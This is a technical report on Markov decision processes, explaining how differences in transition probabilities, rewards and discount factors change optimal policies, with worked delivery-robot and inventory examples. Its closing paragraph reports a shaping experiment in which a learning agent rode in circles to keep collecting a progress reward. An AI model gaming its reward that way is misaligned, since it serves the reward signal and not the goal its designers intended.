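# How differences in transition probabilities, rewards and discount factors change the optimal policy

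## Markov decision processes and optimal policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making repeated decisions in a world that changes partly by chance and partly because of the agent's actions. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward, and the world then moves to a new state. The model underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) lists healthcare, finance and game playing among the applications of MDPs.

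Solving an MDP means finding a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. The solution depends on how likely each outcome is, how much it is worth, and how heavily future rewards count. Two agents with the same options in the same situation can assign different values to these quantities and reach different rules, each correct for the values used to find it. Some formal tools are needed to determine when this happens, what losses result, and how one agent can understand the other's choices.

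### The parts of the model

An MDP has five parts, which the lecture notes in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* write as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ).

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions, both finite throughout what follows. A state must contain everything relevant to the decision. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, require the state and the chosen action together to determine the transition probabilities and rewards, so that the earlier history adds nothing. This is the Markov property that gives the model its name.

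The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a) for taking that action in that state. Sometimes it is more natural to let the reward depend on the next state as well, in which case r(s, a) is the average reward over the possible next states, weighted by P(s′ | s, a).

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so an agent with a γ near 0 favors immediate rewards, while a γ near 1 gives later rewards more weight.

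A small example shows the parts at work. A delivery robot stands at a fork. If it chooses "near", it earns 4 at once and the task ends. If it chooses "far", it earns nothing on the first two steps; on the third it earns 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Written out as an MDP, the example has five states:

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
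|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | near | Delivered | 1 | 4 |
| Fork | far | Road | 1 | 0 |
| Road | continue | Doorstep | 1 | 0 |
| Doorstep | continue | Delivered | 0.8 | 10 |
| Doorstep | continue | Failed | 0.2 | 0 |

The robot has a choice of actions only at the fork. Once it reaches "delivered" or "failed", it stays there and earns nothing more. Puterman and Chan model the end of a task in the same way, with a state whose only action is to do nothing.

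Not everyone counts the discount factor γ as part of the MDP. Puterman and Chan leave it off their list of components, and Grand-Clément and Petrik introduce it only when they define optimality. The difference is one of convention, but counting γ as part of the model allows two models to differ in γ alone.

The interpretation of γ also varies. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe it as the decision maker's preference for current over later rewards, and add that in some applications it is only an artificial parameter that helps an algorithm converge. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) treats γ as the probability that the process survives each step. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away then counts for 0.81 of its value because the agent has an 81% chance of surviving to collect it.

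The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … and gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead the agent looks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses it to space out the discount factors in its experiments, where 0.5 corresponds to 2 steps and 0.75 to 4. The robot's discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps.

Rewards at or beyond the effective horizon still carry weight, though. At γ = 0.9, where the horizon is 10 steps, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. Definitions of the term also vary. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines "effective horizon" as the delay after which half the total weight is used up, which is about 6.6 steps for γ = 0.9, and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". In this report, "effective horizon" always means 1/(1−γ).

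### Policies, values and visits

A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value in a state s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect when it starts in s and follows the rule from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The robot can choose between two policies. Going near has a value of 4. Going far gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8 on the third step. Rewards on that step are weighted by 0.9² = 0.81, so the value of going far is 0.81 × 8 = 6.48.

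A second, often more useful way to reach the same figure is to count how often the agent visits each state, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. These weighted counts form the policy's visit distribution. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair; adding up over the actions gives the count for each state. A robot that goes far makes 1 discounted visit to the fork, 0.9 to the road and 0.81 to the doorstep. The remaining 7.29 fall on the two end states.

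These visits add up to 10, the effective horizon, under any policy, so a policy can only change how they are divided among the states. A policy's value is the number of visits to each state multiplied by the expected reward there, summed over the states. Only the doorstep contributes to the far policy's value, which is 0.81 × 8 = 6.48.

For a fixed policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ determine the discounted visit counts, and the rewards weight those counts to give the policy's value. Changing the transition probabilities or γ can therefore change the policy's visit counts, but changing the rewards cannot.

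### What makes a policy optimal

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that is deterministic (it picks one definite action in each state) and stationary (it picks the same action at every visit). The same policy is therefore best from every starting state, and an agent cannot do better by remembering its past or choosing at random.

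The argument runs through the Bellman optimality equation. Let V(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. Then

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best an agent can do from here is to pick the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted best value of wherever it lands. The expression in brackets is the action value, Q(s, a): the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

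For the robot, we can solve the equation backwards from the end. The doorstep has a value of 8. The road is one step earlier and gives no reward itself, so its value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. At the fork, Q(fork, far) = 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 and Q(fork, near) = 4, which makes far the optimal action.

Many MDPs contain loops and have no end to work back from, but they can still be solved with discounting. If any two guesses at V are put through the right-hand side of the equation, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeating this operation therefore moves every starting guess towards the same answer, which is the equation's only solution. This algorithm is called value iteration. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess is within the possible range of values, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ/(1−γ), as Belomestny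 and colleagues show.

It remains to show that an optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. RL Theory uses the visit distribution to rule out the need for memory. For any policy, even one that depends on the past, and any fixed starting state, there is a simpler policy that depends only on the current state. It picks each action in proportion to the discounted number of times the original policy takes that action in that state. Both policies make the same discounted number of visits to every state-action pair, so they have the same value from that starting state.

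An optimal policy does not need to choose actions at random. Suppose the agent always takes an action with the highest Q in its current state. By the Bellman equation, following this rule for one step and then collecting the optimal value V is worth exactly V. The same is true for any number of steps, so in the limit the rule alone achieves V.

The theorem guarantees at least one optimal policy, but there may be several. When two actions in a state share the highest Q, the agent can take either. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) shows that a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it picks a highest-Q action in every state. Ties arise easily, and RL Theory points out that listing the same action under two names is enough to create one. "The optimal policy" is therefore often shorthand for a set of policies. That set depends on γ, and Grand-Clément and Petrik are particularly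 interested in policies that stay optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, called Blackwell optimal policies.

### The action gap

The usual measure of how clear-cut the choice is in a given state is the action gap, the difference in Q between the best action and the next best. At the fork it is 6.48 − 4 = 2.48. The wider the gap, the larger the errors in estimated values can be before the agent ranks the wrong action first. When actions tie for best, the gap is zero, even though choosing any of them does no harm. Lee avoids this problem by measuring the gap between the best action and the best one that is not optimal.

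The gap measures only the loss from a single deviation, because Q assumes optimal behaviour after the first step. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating a piece gives a reward of 1 but carries an even chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The example sets the value of the bad state so that abstaining is better by a small margin ε.

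The action gap, ε, is the loss from eating once and abstaining ever after. An agent that eats at every opportunity repeats the mistake, so it loses ε/(1−γ/2), or about 1.8ε at γ = 0.9.

*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the same objection and proposes a "policy gap" instead, which is the smallest difference in value, at a given state, between a policy and any other that acts differently there. The robot passes its fork only once, so its action gap and policy gap are equal, and 2.48 is also the whole difference in value between the two policies. In models where the agent returns to the same state, the action gap can understate how much value a wrong policy loses.

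### Two models of the same situation

Suppose two MDPs, (S, A, P₁, r₁, γ₁) and (S, A, P₂, r₂, γ₂), have the same states and actions but differ in at least one of transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. A policy maps states to actions, so a policy computed for one MDP can also be used in the other, though its value there may be low.

Pairs like this arise whenever an agent has to learn its model from data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that observes a limited number of outcomes for each action, estimates the probabilities from them and then follows the policy that is optimal in the estimated model. For example, a robot that has seen four out of five far deliveries succeed will use a success probability of 0.8, whatever the true rate is. The paper measures the resulting loss as the largest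 difference, over all states, between the value of the truly optimal policy and the value of the agent's policy, with both evaluated in the true model.

The two models in their study can also differ in the discount factor. The problem's own γ is used to evaluate a policy, but the agent may plan with a different γ, for example because looking less far ahead saves computation. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, likewise treat the discount factor as a choice the designer must make when formulating a real problem as an MDP. Two designers may therefore choose different values.

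Transition probabilities describe the world, so when two estimates of them conflict, at least one is wrong. Rewards and discount factors often describe what somebody wants. Two people who agree on every probability may still value a distant delivery differently, or differ in how long they are willing to wait for it, so they can have different optimal policies without either being mistaken.

Someone watching an agent also has their own model of its task. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) represents this with one MDP for a robot and another for the human who judges it, which differ in transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot carries packages to a chute but occasionally detours to a particular spot on the floor, which puzzles a new employee. The spot is a docking station where the robot recharges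 and must have fragile boxes checked. The robot's policy is optimal in its own model, but an employee who assumes the battery is full will think the detour wastes time.

In such cases, the agent's model is the MDP it used to choose its policy, and the listener's model is the MDP the other party uses to judge that policy. Model reconciliation means explaining a decision by telling the listener which parts of the two models differ. The fork is a small example of the same puzzle for an observer, who sees the robot pass up a guaranteed reward of 4 and receive nothing for two steps.

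## When a difference between two models changes the optimal policy

An observer who would have taken the near delivery must have a different model from the robot's. But two models can disagree on every reward and still have the same optimal policy. Even when the optimal policies differ, choosing the wrong one may reduce the expected return very little.

Comparing two models raises three separate questions: how much the optimal value V changes from one to the other (the value shift), whether the optimal policy changes, and how much value an agent gives up in one model by following a policy that is optimal in the other (the loss). The table below varies the rewards in the robot's task and keeps its transition probabilities and discount factor fixed.

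| Near and far rewards, model 1 | Near and far rewards, model 2 | Value shift at the fork | Optimal action | Loss in model 1 from model 2's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 8 and 20 | 6.48 | far in both | 0 |
| 6.47 and 10 | 6.49 and 10 | 0.01 | far, then near | 0.01 |
| 4 and 10 | 6.50 and 10 | 0.02 | far, then near | 2.48 |

Doubling the rewards doubles the value of both policies, so the optimal value moves a long way and the robot still goes far. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, prove the general rule: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which policy is optimal. (The constant has to go to every state, including the end states where the robot otherwise earns nothing.)

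Changes in the transition probabilities can also leave the optimal policy unchanged. Engineers often model a machine with continuous states, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Leaving random noise out of such a model changes every state's value by the same constant but doesn't change the optimal policy.

With a near reward of 6.47, the two choices at the fork have almost the same value. Raising that reward by 0.02 changes the optimal policy, but the value of either choice is within 0.01 of the optimum.

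When the near reward rises from 4 to 6.50, the optimal value rises only from 6.48 to 6.50. Yet an agent that trusts the second model and goes near loses 2.48 if the first model is true, while an agent that goes far loses only 0.02 if the second is true. A small change in the optimal value therefore does not guarantee a small loss. V is the value of the best action in each model, so it rose by only 0.02 even though the value of going near rose by 2.5.

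### The margin test

Comparing all the action values, and not only the best ones, gives a simple test for whether the policy can change. Suppose model 1 has a single best action in every state, and let g be its smallest action gap. Suppose also that every action value in model 2 is within less than g/2 of its counterpart in model 1. Take any state s, its best action a in model 1, and any other action b. Then

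Q₂(s, a) > Q₁(s, a) − g/2 ≥ Q₁(s, b) + g/2 > Q₂(s, b).

The outer steps use the limit on how far the action values move, and the middle step uses the gap. Action a therefore remains the best, so both models have the same optimal policy. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) uses this argument for an agent that estimates Q from experience. Once the largest error in its estimate is below half the gap, the agent picks the right action in every state.

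The robot has a choice only at the fork, where going far is worth 2.48 more than going near. It keeps going far as long as every action value changes by less than half that gap, or 1.24. A larger limit would not work in general, because if near gains 1.24 and far loses 1.24, both are worth 5.24.

Two models can fail the test and still have the same optimal policy. Doubling the rewards moves Q(fork, far) by 6.48, well above the threshold, but Q(fork, near) moves in the same direction and the ranking of the two actions stays the same.

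When actions tie for best, the test still works with Lee's version of the gap, which ignores ties. The same chain of inequalities then shows that no action that is suboptimal in model 1 can become optimal in model 2. Actions that tie for best in model 1 may no longer tie in model 2, but a policy that is optimal in model 2 still loses no value in model 1.

A near-tie in one remote state can also make g tiny for the whole model. Using each state's own gap instead avoids this problem. The chain of inequalities involves only one state at a time, so the policy can change only in states whose gap is at most twice the largest change in the action values.

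Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, suggest leaving out states that do not matter to the objective, for example those the agent never visits. They study an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities drift over time. If all action values move by at most ε, the gap between the best and second-best action values shrinks by at most 2ε, so the agent can work out a "gap-safe" range of drift within which its policy remains optimal. In small ring-shaped MDPs that they could solve exactly, these ranges correctly excluded stretches where the top two actions were nearly tied.

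### How far the values can move

The margin test needs a bound on how much the action values can change, preferably one that does not require solving both models. Csáji and Monostori (2008) prove such a bound for transition probabilities, rewards and discount factors in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*. They minimise costs, but the results apply unchanged to rewards.

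Let R be the size of the largest reward, and let ε be the largest difference between the two models' rewards for the same state and action. Let d be the largest total difference between their transition probabilities for the same state and action, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. For example, moving half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another gives d = 0.01.

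The table shows the three bounds and their values when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the models differ by 0.01 in one part at a time. In the discount row, the second model's γ is 0.01 lower than the first's.

| What differs | Largest possible shift in optimal value | At γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | ε/(1−γ) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Transition probabilities | γRd/(1−γ)² | 0.9 | 99 |
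| Discount factor | R\|γ₁−γ₂\|/((1−γ₁)(1−γ₂)) | 0.91 | 50 |
| *For scale: largest possible value* | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 |

All three proofs follow the same plan. Let D be the largest difference between the two models' optimal values in any state. In a given state, take the action that is best in the model with the higher optimal value. The other model's optimal value is at least its value for that action, so the difference between the optimal values is no larger than the difference between the action's values in the two models. That difference is made up of an immediate part δ, which comes from the component that differs, and a delayed part of at most γD, which comes from the values of the next states. Hence D ≤ δ + γD, so D ≤ δ/(1−γ).

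For rewards, δ = ε. For transition probabilities, the agent sometimes lands in the wrong state, and the loss depends on the states' values, which can be as large as R/(1−γ). This gives δ = γdR/(1−γ), and dividing by 1−γ gives (1−γ)² in the denominator. For discount factors, the next state's value has the wrong weight, so δ = |γ₁−γ₂|R/(1−γ₁). The delayed part is then γ₂D, which introduces the factor 1/(1−γ₂).

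Csáji and Monostori show that the same bounds hold for action values, so the margin test can use them directly. If two models differ in several parts, one can change each part in turn and add the bounds. Their transition bound improves on an older one that grew with the number of states. When the transition probabilities of two models differ completely for a single action in an MDP with n states, the older bound is n/2 times as large.

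A bound is informative only if it is small compared with the range of possible values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every value lies between 0 and 100, so a bound of 99 on the change in the optimal value rules out almost nothing. An error of the same size in the rewards changes the optimal value by at most 1.

An experiment by Csáji and Monostori gives indirect evidence for the same conclusion. They trained SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, in grid worlds whose costs and transition probabilities kept changing, with 1,000 random worlds for each combination of disturbance sizes and 10,000 episodes in each world. The algorithm tolerated large disturbances to the costs, but large disturbances to the transition probabilities badly hurt its performance. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested learning in a changing environment rather than planning with one fixed,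 wrong model.

The bounds can be very conservative even when they are informative. For the robot, a reward error of ε changes the action values by at most 10ε, so the test guarantees that the far route stays optimal for errors below 0.124. If the end states still have zero reward, the worst case adds ε to the reward for the near delivery and subtracts ε from the reward at each of the far route's three steps. The optimal policy then changes only when ε reaches 2.48/3.71, or about 0.67.

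### Why the discount factor behaves differently

The fraction |γ₁−γ₂|/((1−γ₁)(1−γ₂)) in the discount bound equals the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ₁) and 1/(1−γ₂). Raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 50 steps to 100, but raising it from 0.89 to 0.9 lengthens the horizon only from about 9 steps to 10.

Csáji and Monostori give an example in which changing the discount factor by less than 1 can change the value by an arbitrarily large amount. Their MDP has one state and one action, which returns to the same state and yields a reward of 1 each time. Its value is 1 at γ = 0 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

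The optimal value is not Lipschitz continuous in the discount factor. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed constant times the change in its input. For a fixed γ, such constants exist for rewards and transition probabilities, namely the factors 1/(1−γ) and γR/(1−γ)² in the table. For discount factors, a constant exists only if γ is kept below some γ₀ < 1, in which case R/(1−γ₀)² works.

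The example has only one action, so the optimal policy cannot change and the loss is always zero, however much the value changes.

The robot's fork shows a milder version. Suppose an observer uses γ = 0.85 instead of 0.9. The largest expected reward is 8, so the bound allows the action values to move by up to 26.7. This is far above the threshold of 1.24, so the bound can't show that the margin test passes. The exact action values do pass the test, because going far is worth 0.85² × 8 = 5.78, a drop of only 0.70.

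Csáji and Monostori also prove that a change in the discount factor is equivalent to a suitable change in the rewards, so they leave discount factor changes out of their combined result.

### The loss from acting on a wrong model

That combined result concerns an agent that takes its values from a wrong model and acts in the real world. It starts from an older theorem: if the agent's estimate of V is within η of the truth everywhere, and the agent picks the action that looks best one step ahead, it loses at most 2γη/(1−γ). Csáji and Monostori replace η with their reward and transition bounds and obtain

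loss ≤ (2γ/(1−γ)) × [ ε/(1−γ) + γcd/(1−γ)² ],

where c is the size of the largest reward in whichever model has the smaller one.

The older theorem assumes that the agent looks one step ahead with the true rewards and transition probabilities, and uses the wrong model only for the values of the states that follow. Its formula therefore gives a loss of zero at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about immediate rewards. An agent that plans entirely in the wrong model can still lose something at γ = 0 if it has those rewards wrong, so that case needs a different argument.

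That argument rests on the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted an agent exploring an unknown MDP to be able to determine when its estimates were good enough to plan with. Their lemma compares the value of one fixed policy in two models. If every reward and each individual transition probability is accurate to within roughly (ε′/(NTG))², every policy's value is accurate to within ε′. Here N is the number of states, T is a planning horizon long enough for later rewards to add little, and G is the largest total reward over T steps.

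The proof first sets aside all paths that include a very unlikely transition, because together they contribute little to the value. On the remaining paths, a small error in a probability is also small relative to that probability, so the estimated probability of a whole path is nearly right. The accuracy required grows only polynomially with N and T. Kearns and Singh could therefore define a state as "known" after a manageable number of visits.

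Researchers now usually state the lemma with explicit constants, as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* does in its 2026 version of the lemma. For rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed policy's value changes by at most

B = ε/(1−γ) + γd/(2(1−γ)²).

The transition term is half as large as Csáji and Monostori's. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows why by expressing the change in value as a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors. Each error is the difference between two averages of the same value function. Adding a constant to that function doesn't change the difference, so only half the function's range matters, rather than its maximum.

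Let π₁ be optimal in the true model and π₂ in the wrong one. The value of π₁ is at most B lower in the wrong model than in the true one. Switching to π₂ in the wrong model doesn't lower the value, because π₂ is optimal there. Evaluating π₂ in the true model instead lowers its value by at most B. The loss from using π₂ rather than π₁ in the true model is therefore at most 2B.

### Tighter bounds

Even the halved transition term is too pessimistic when γ is close to 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the way the standard proof adds up errors. It counts a fresh error of size d at every step, and over a long horizon these add up to more than the whole probability. They track instead how much the two models' predictions overlap. At least a share 1 − d/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − d/2)ᵗ remains after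 t steps. Their bound for a fixed policy is

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1 − γ(1−d/2)).

A two-state example proves that no smaller bound is possible. In the true model, the good state gives a reward of 1 at each step, the bad state gives 0, and each state returns to itself forever. In the wrong model, the good state gives a reward of 1−ε and moves to the bad state with probability d/2 at each step. This chance of moving acts like extra discounting because it multiplies γ by 1 − d/2.

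The next table gives the bounds for a model whose rewards and transition probabilities are both off by 0.01, again with true rewards between 0 and 1. The top row is for an agent with the correct one-step lookahead, and the two rows below it are for an agent that plans entirely in the wrong model.

| Bound on the loss | At γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Csáji and Monostori, combined | 18 | 19,800 |
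| Twice the standard simulation lemma | 1.1 | 101 |
| Twice Lobel and Parr's bound | 1.05 | 67.6 |
| *For scale: largest possible loss* | 10 | 100 |

Csáji and Monostori's formula gives a bound above the largest possible loss at both discount factors. At γ = 0.99, only Lobel and Parr's formula gives a bound below it. They proved tightness only for the value of a single policy, so the worst-case loss may be lower than twice their figure.

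Further progress requires knowing more about the problem than the size of the errors. The bound of Bozkurt and colleagues uses the actual range of the wrong model's optimal values:

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × [ ε + γd × (range of V₂)/2 ].

The agent has already computed V₂ to find its policy, so the range of its values is easy to obtain. If the values differ by at most 2 between states, a transition error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 causes a loss of at most 1.98. With the full possible range of 100, the bound would be 99. Bozkurt and colleagues also rescale or shift the true model's rewards before comparing the models, so the loss bound is zero for a model that only doubles every reward and adds 1.

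*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) offers a related measure that counts a difference in transition probabilities only to the extent that it changes the expected optimal value, so confusing two equally good states does not increase the measured difference.

In some problems, adding up differences in probability is the wrong measure. Suppose two models predict with certainty that a robot arm will stop at points a millimetre apart. Their predictions share no outcome, so d is 2, the largest it can be. For smooth, deterministic problems, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures the distance between the predicted points. If a small displacement can grow by at most a factor of L in one step under the policy, the paper's transition term contains 1/((1−γ)(1−γL)) where the standard bound has 1/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.9, 1/(1−γL)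 is about 9, while the 1/(1−γ) it replaces is 100. The bound no longer applies if γL reaches 1, because small displacements can then grow too fast.

*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) extends loss bounds to agents that cannot observe the state and instead act as if their best estimate of it were correct.

A small enough bound on the loss can also prove that a policy is optimal. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) considers a finite set of policies, in which the best suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by a positive amount Δ. Any policy's loss is then either zero or at least Δ, so a guarantee that the loss is below Δ proves that it is zero. For the robot at its fork, Δ is 2.48, so a guarantee that the loss is below 2.48 proves that the robot has chosen far. The argument fails if the agent may also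 randomise, because a policy that goes near once in a million trips loses almost nothing but is still not optimal.

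## Differences in rewards

At the fork, the far reward can fall from 10 to about 6.17 before the robot should go near instead. Going far is worth 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648 times the far reward, which at 6.17 is about 4, the value of going near. This is easy to calculate because changing the rewards doesn't change how often the robot visits each state under a given policy. For the same reason, one can compute exactly which rewards keep a policy optimal, instead of relying on the error bounds for two models that differ by a given amount.

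### The rewards for which a policy is optimal

In matrix form, the visit-weighted sum of rewards that gives a policy's value is

V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r^π,

where P^π is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, r^π lists the expected reward the policy collects in each state, and I is the identity matrix. Row s of the inverse matrix is the visit distribution of an agent that starts in s. With P^π and γ fixed, the value is linear in the rewards. Raising the reward in one state by 1 raises the policy's value by the discounted number of visits to that state.

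A policy is optimal if its value is at least as high as that of every other policy. Values are linear in the rewards, so each comparison with another policy requires a certain weighted sum of the rewards to be nonnegative. A reward function can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state and action. Each condition then restricts the points to one side of a plane through the origin. The points that meet all the conditions form a convex cone, a region with flat sides that contains every positive multiple of its points and every point on the line segment between any two of them.

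Going far is optimal for the robot when 0.648f ≥ n, where n is the near reward and f is the far reward. This single inequality defines the cone, whose boundary is a straight line through the origin that passes through n = 4, f ≈ 6.17 and n = 6.48, f = 10.

In larger problems the number of rival policies explodes, but the Bellman equation makes most of the comparisons unnecessary. It is enough to check that no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, does better. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used this to describe all the rewards that could explain a given policy. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state, and label the policy's action in every state a₁. The policy is then optimal exactly when

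(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every other action a, with the inequality holding in each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the Bellman equation. The current state pays the same whatever the agent does, so the best action is simply the one with the highest expected value at the next state.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities for every policy and is the tip that all the cones share. Knowing that a policy is optimal is therefore not enough to determine the rewards.

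The cone is convex, so a policy that is optimal under both r₁ and r₂, with the same transition probabilities and γ, is also optimal under any weighted average of the two. Every policy's value under the averaged reward is the same weighted average of its values under r₁ and r₂. No other policy has a higher value under either reward, so none has a higher value under the average. Two people who agree on an optimal policy but have different rewards can therefore average their rewards in any proportion, and the policy will still be optimal.

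If two people's rewards differ, averaging them can produce a policy that neither person would have chosen. For example, if one person values three destinations at 10, 0 and 6, and the other values them at 0, 10 and 6, the averages are 5, 5 and 6. The averaged rewards therefore favor the third destination, which is each person's second choice.

### How far an uncertain reward can move

In practice, often only one or two of the numbers that determine the rewards are uncertain. A shop may know its prices exactly but have only a rough idea of what it costs to keep a customer waiting. One uncertain number may affect the rewards in many states, as the cost of placing an order does. Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, worked out how wrong such numbers can be before the policy computed from them stops being optimal.

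Their method starts from the estimated rewards and the policy π that is optimal for them. For each alternative action in each state, let c be the amount by which the alternative falls short of the policy's own action. Let b be the change in that shortfall for each unit of relative error ρ in the doubtful number, where ρ = 0.1 means that the true number is 10% larger than the estimate. By linearity the shortfall at error ρ is c + bρ, and π stays optimal as long as

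c + bρ ≥ 0 for every state and every alternative action.

Each alternative with a negative b sets an upper limit of −c/b on ρ, and each alternative with a positive b sets a lower limit of −c/b. The interval runs from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. There can be only one interval, because a straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again.

When several rewards are uncertain, their errors can combine to change the optimal policy. Tan and Hartman look for the largest τ such that the policy stays optimal under any combination of errors of up to τ each. For a given alternative policy, the worst case is that every error favours the alternative, which gives τ = c/Σ|bᵢ|. The largest safe τ is the smallest of these values over all the alternatives. At the fork, the far reward alone can fall by 38%, or the near reward alone can rise by 62%, before the optimal policy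 changes. If both may be wrong, going far is certain to stay optimal only for errors up to 2.48/(6.48 + 4), or about 24%.

The main example is a shop that decides each period how much stock to order. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability. Each unit sells for $150, costs $20 to make and costs $5 per period to store. The shop can hold at most three units and owe customers at most one. It must order when it has no stock, and deliveries arrive at the end of the period. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The shop is unsure of the fixed cost of placing an order (about $40) and the penalty for owing a unit (about $100). At these estimates, the optimal policy is to order up to three units whenever stock falls below two.

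| What may be wrong | Where the policy stays optimal |
|---|---|
| Ordering cost only | about $21.70 to $41.70 |
| Backlog penalty only | about $97.20 and above |
| Both, by constant percentages | errors up to 1.7% each |
| Both, by percentages that vary with time and stock level | errors up to 0.9% each |

(Tan and Hartman round the last two figures to 2% and 1%.)

The assumed ordering cost could be 46% too high without changing the optimal policy, but only 4% too low. The 4% limit and the limit on the penalty both come from the decision the shop faces with one unit left. Ordering is then worth $858.50 and waiting a period is worth $857.65, a difference of 85 cents. A shop places 4.9 discounted orders over its future if it orders now and 4.41 if it waits. Each extra dollar of ordering cost therefore lowers the value of ordering by 49 cents more than the value of waiting, and a rise of $1.73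 eliminates the difference. Waiting also adds 0.3 discounted visits to the state in which the shop owes a unit, so a $2.83 fall in the penalty would also eliminate the 85-cent difference.

The lower limit on the ordering cost, about $21.70, has a different cause. Below it, placing an order is cheap enough that the shop does better with smaller, more frequent orders.

These results allow much larger errors than the general margin test from the reward error bound, which at a gap of 85 cents would guarantee the policy only for reward errors below about 4 cents. That test has to allow for errors that raise the reward of one action and lower that of another in every state. Here, a wrong ordering cost shifts the values of both actions in the same direction, so most of the error cancels when they are compared.

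Errors cancel less when they can vary over time. An order may be expensive today and cheap next week, which is the worst case for a shop that orders now. This is why the tolerance in the last row is about half the one above it. Tan and Hartman prove that letting errors vary can never increase the tolerance. Letting them vary makes no difference for a number that affects the reward in only one state, such as the backlog penalty.

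Crossing a limit need not be expensive, though. If the true ordering cost were $45, the optimal policy would be to order only when the shelf was empty. A shop that started with one unit and kept the old policy would earn $834.00 instead of $840.40. Values change linearly within the region where each policy is best, so the loss starts at zero at the limit and grows with the distance past it.

### Changes that never alter the optimal policy

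Some differences in rewards don't change the optimal policy, however large they are. The simplest example is multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out has no effect on the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are. Multiplying by a negative constant reverses the ranking of policies, even if the constant is close to zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this to show that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies: 0.001r and −0.001r are almost equal but give opposite rankings, while r and 1,000r are far apart but give the same ranking.

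Potential shaping came out of attempts to speed up learning by adding rewards for progress. Such rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward again on each lap.

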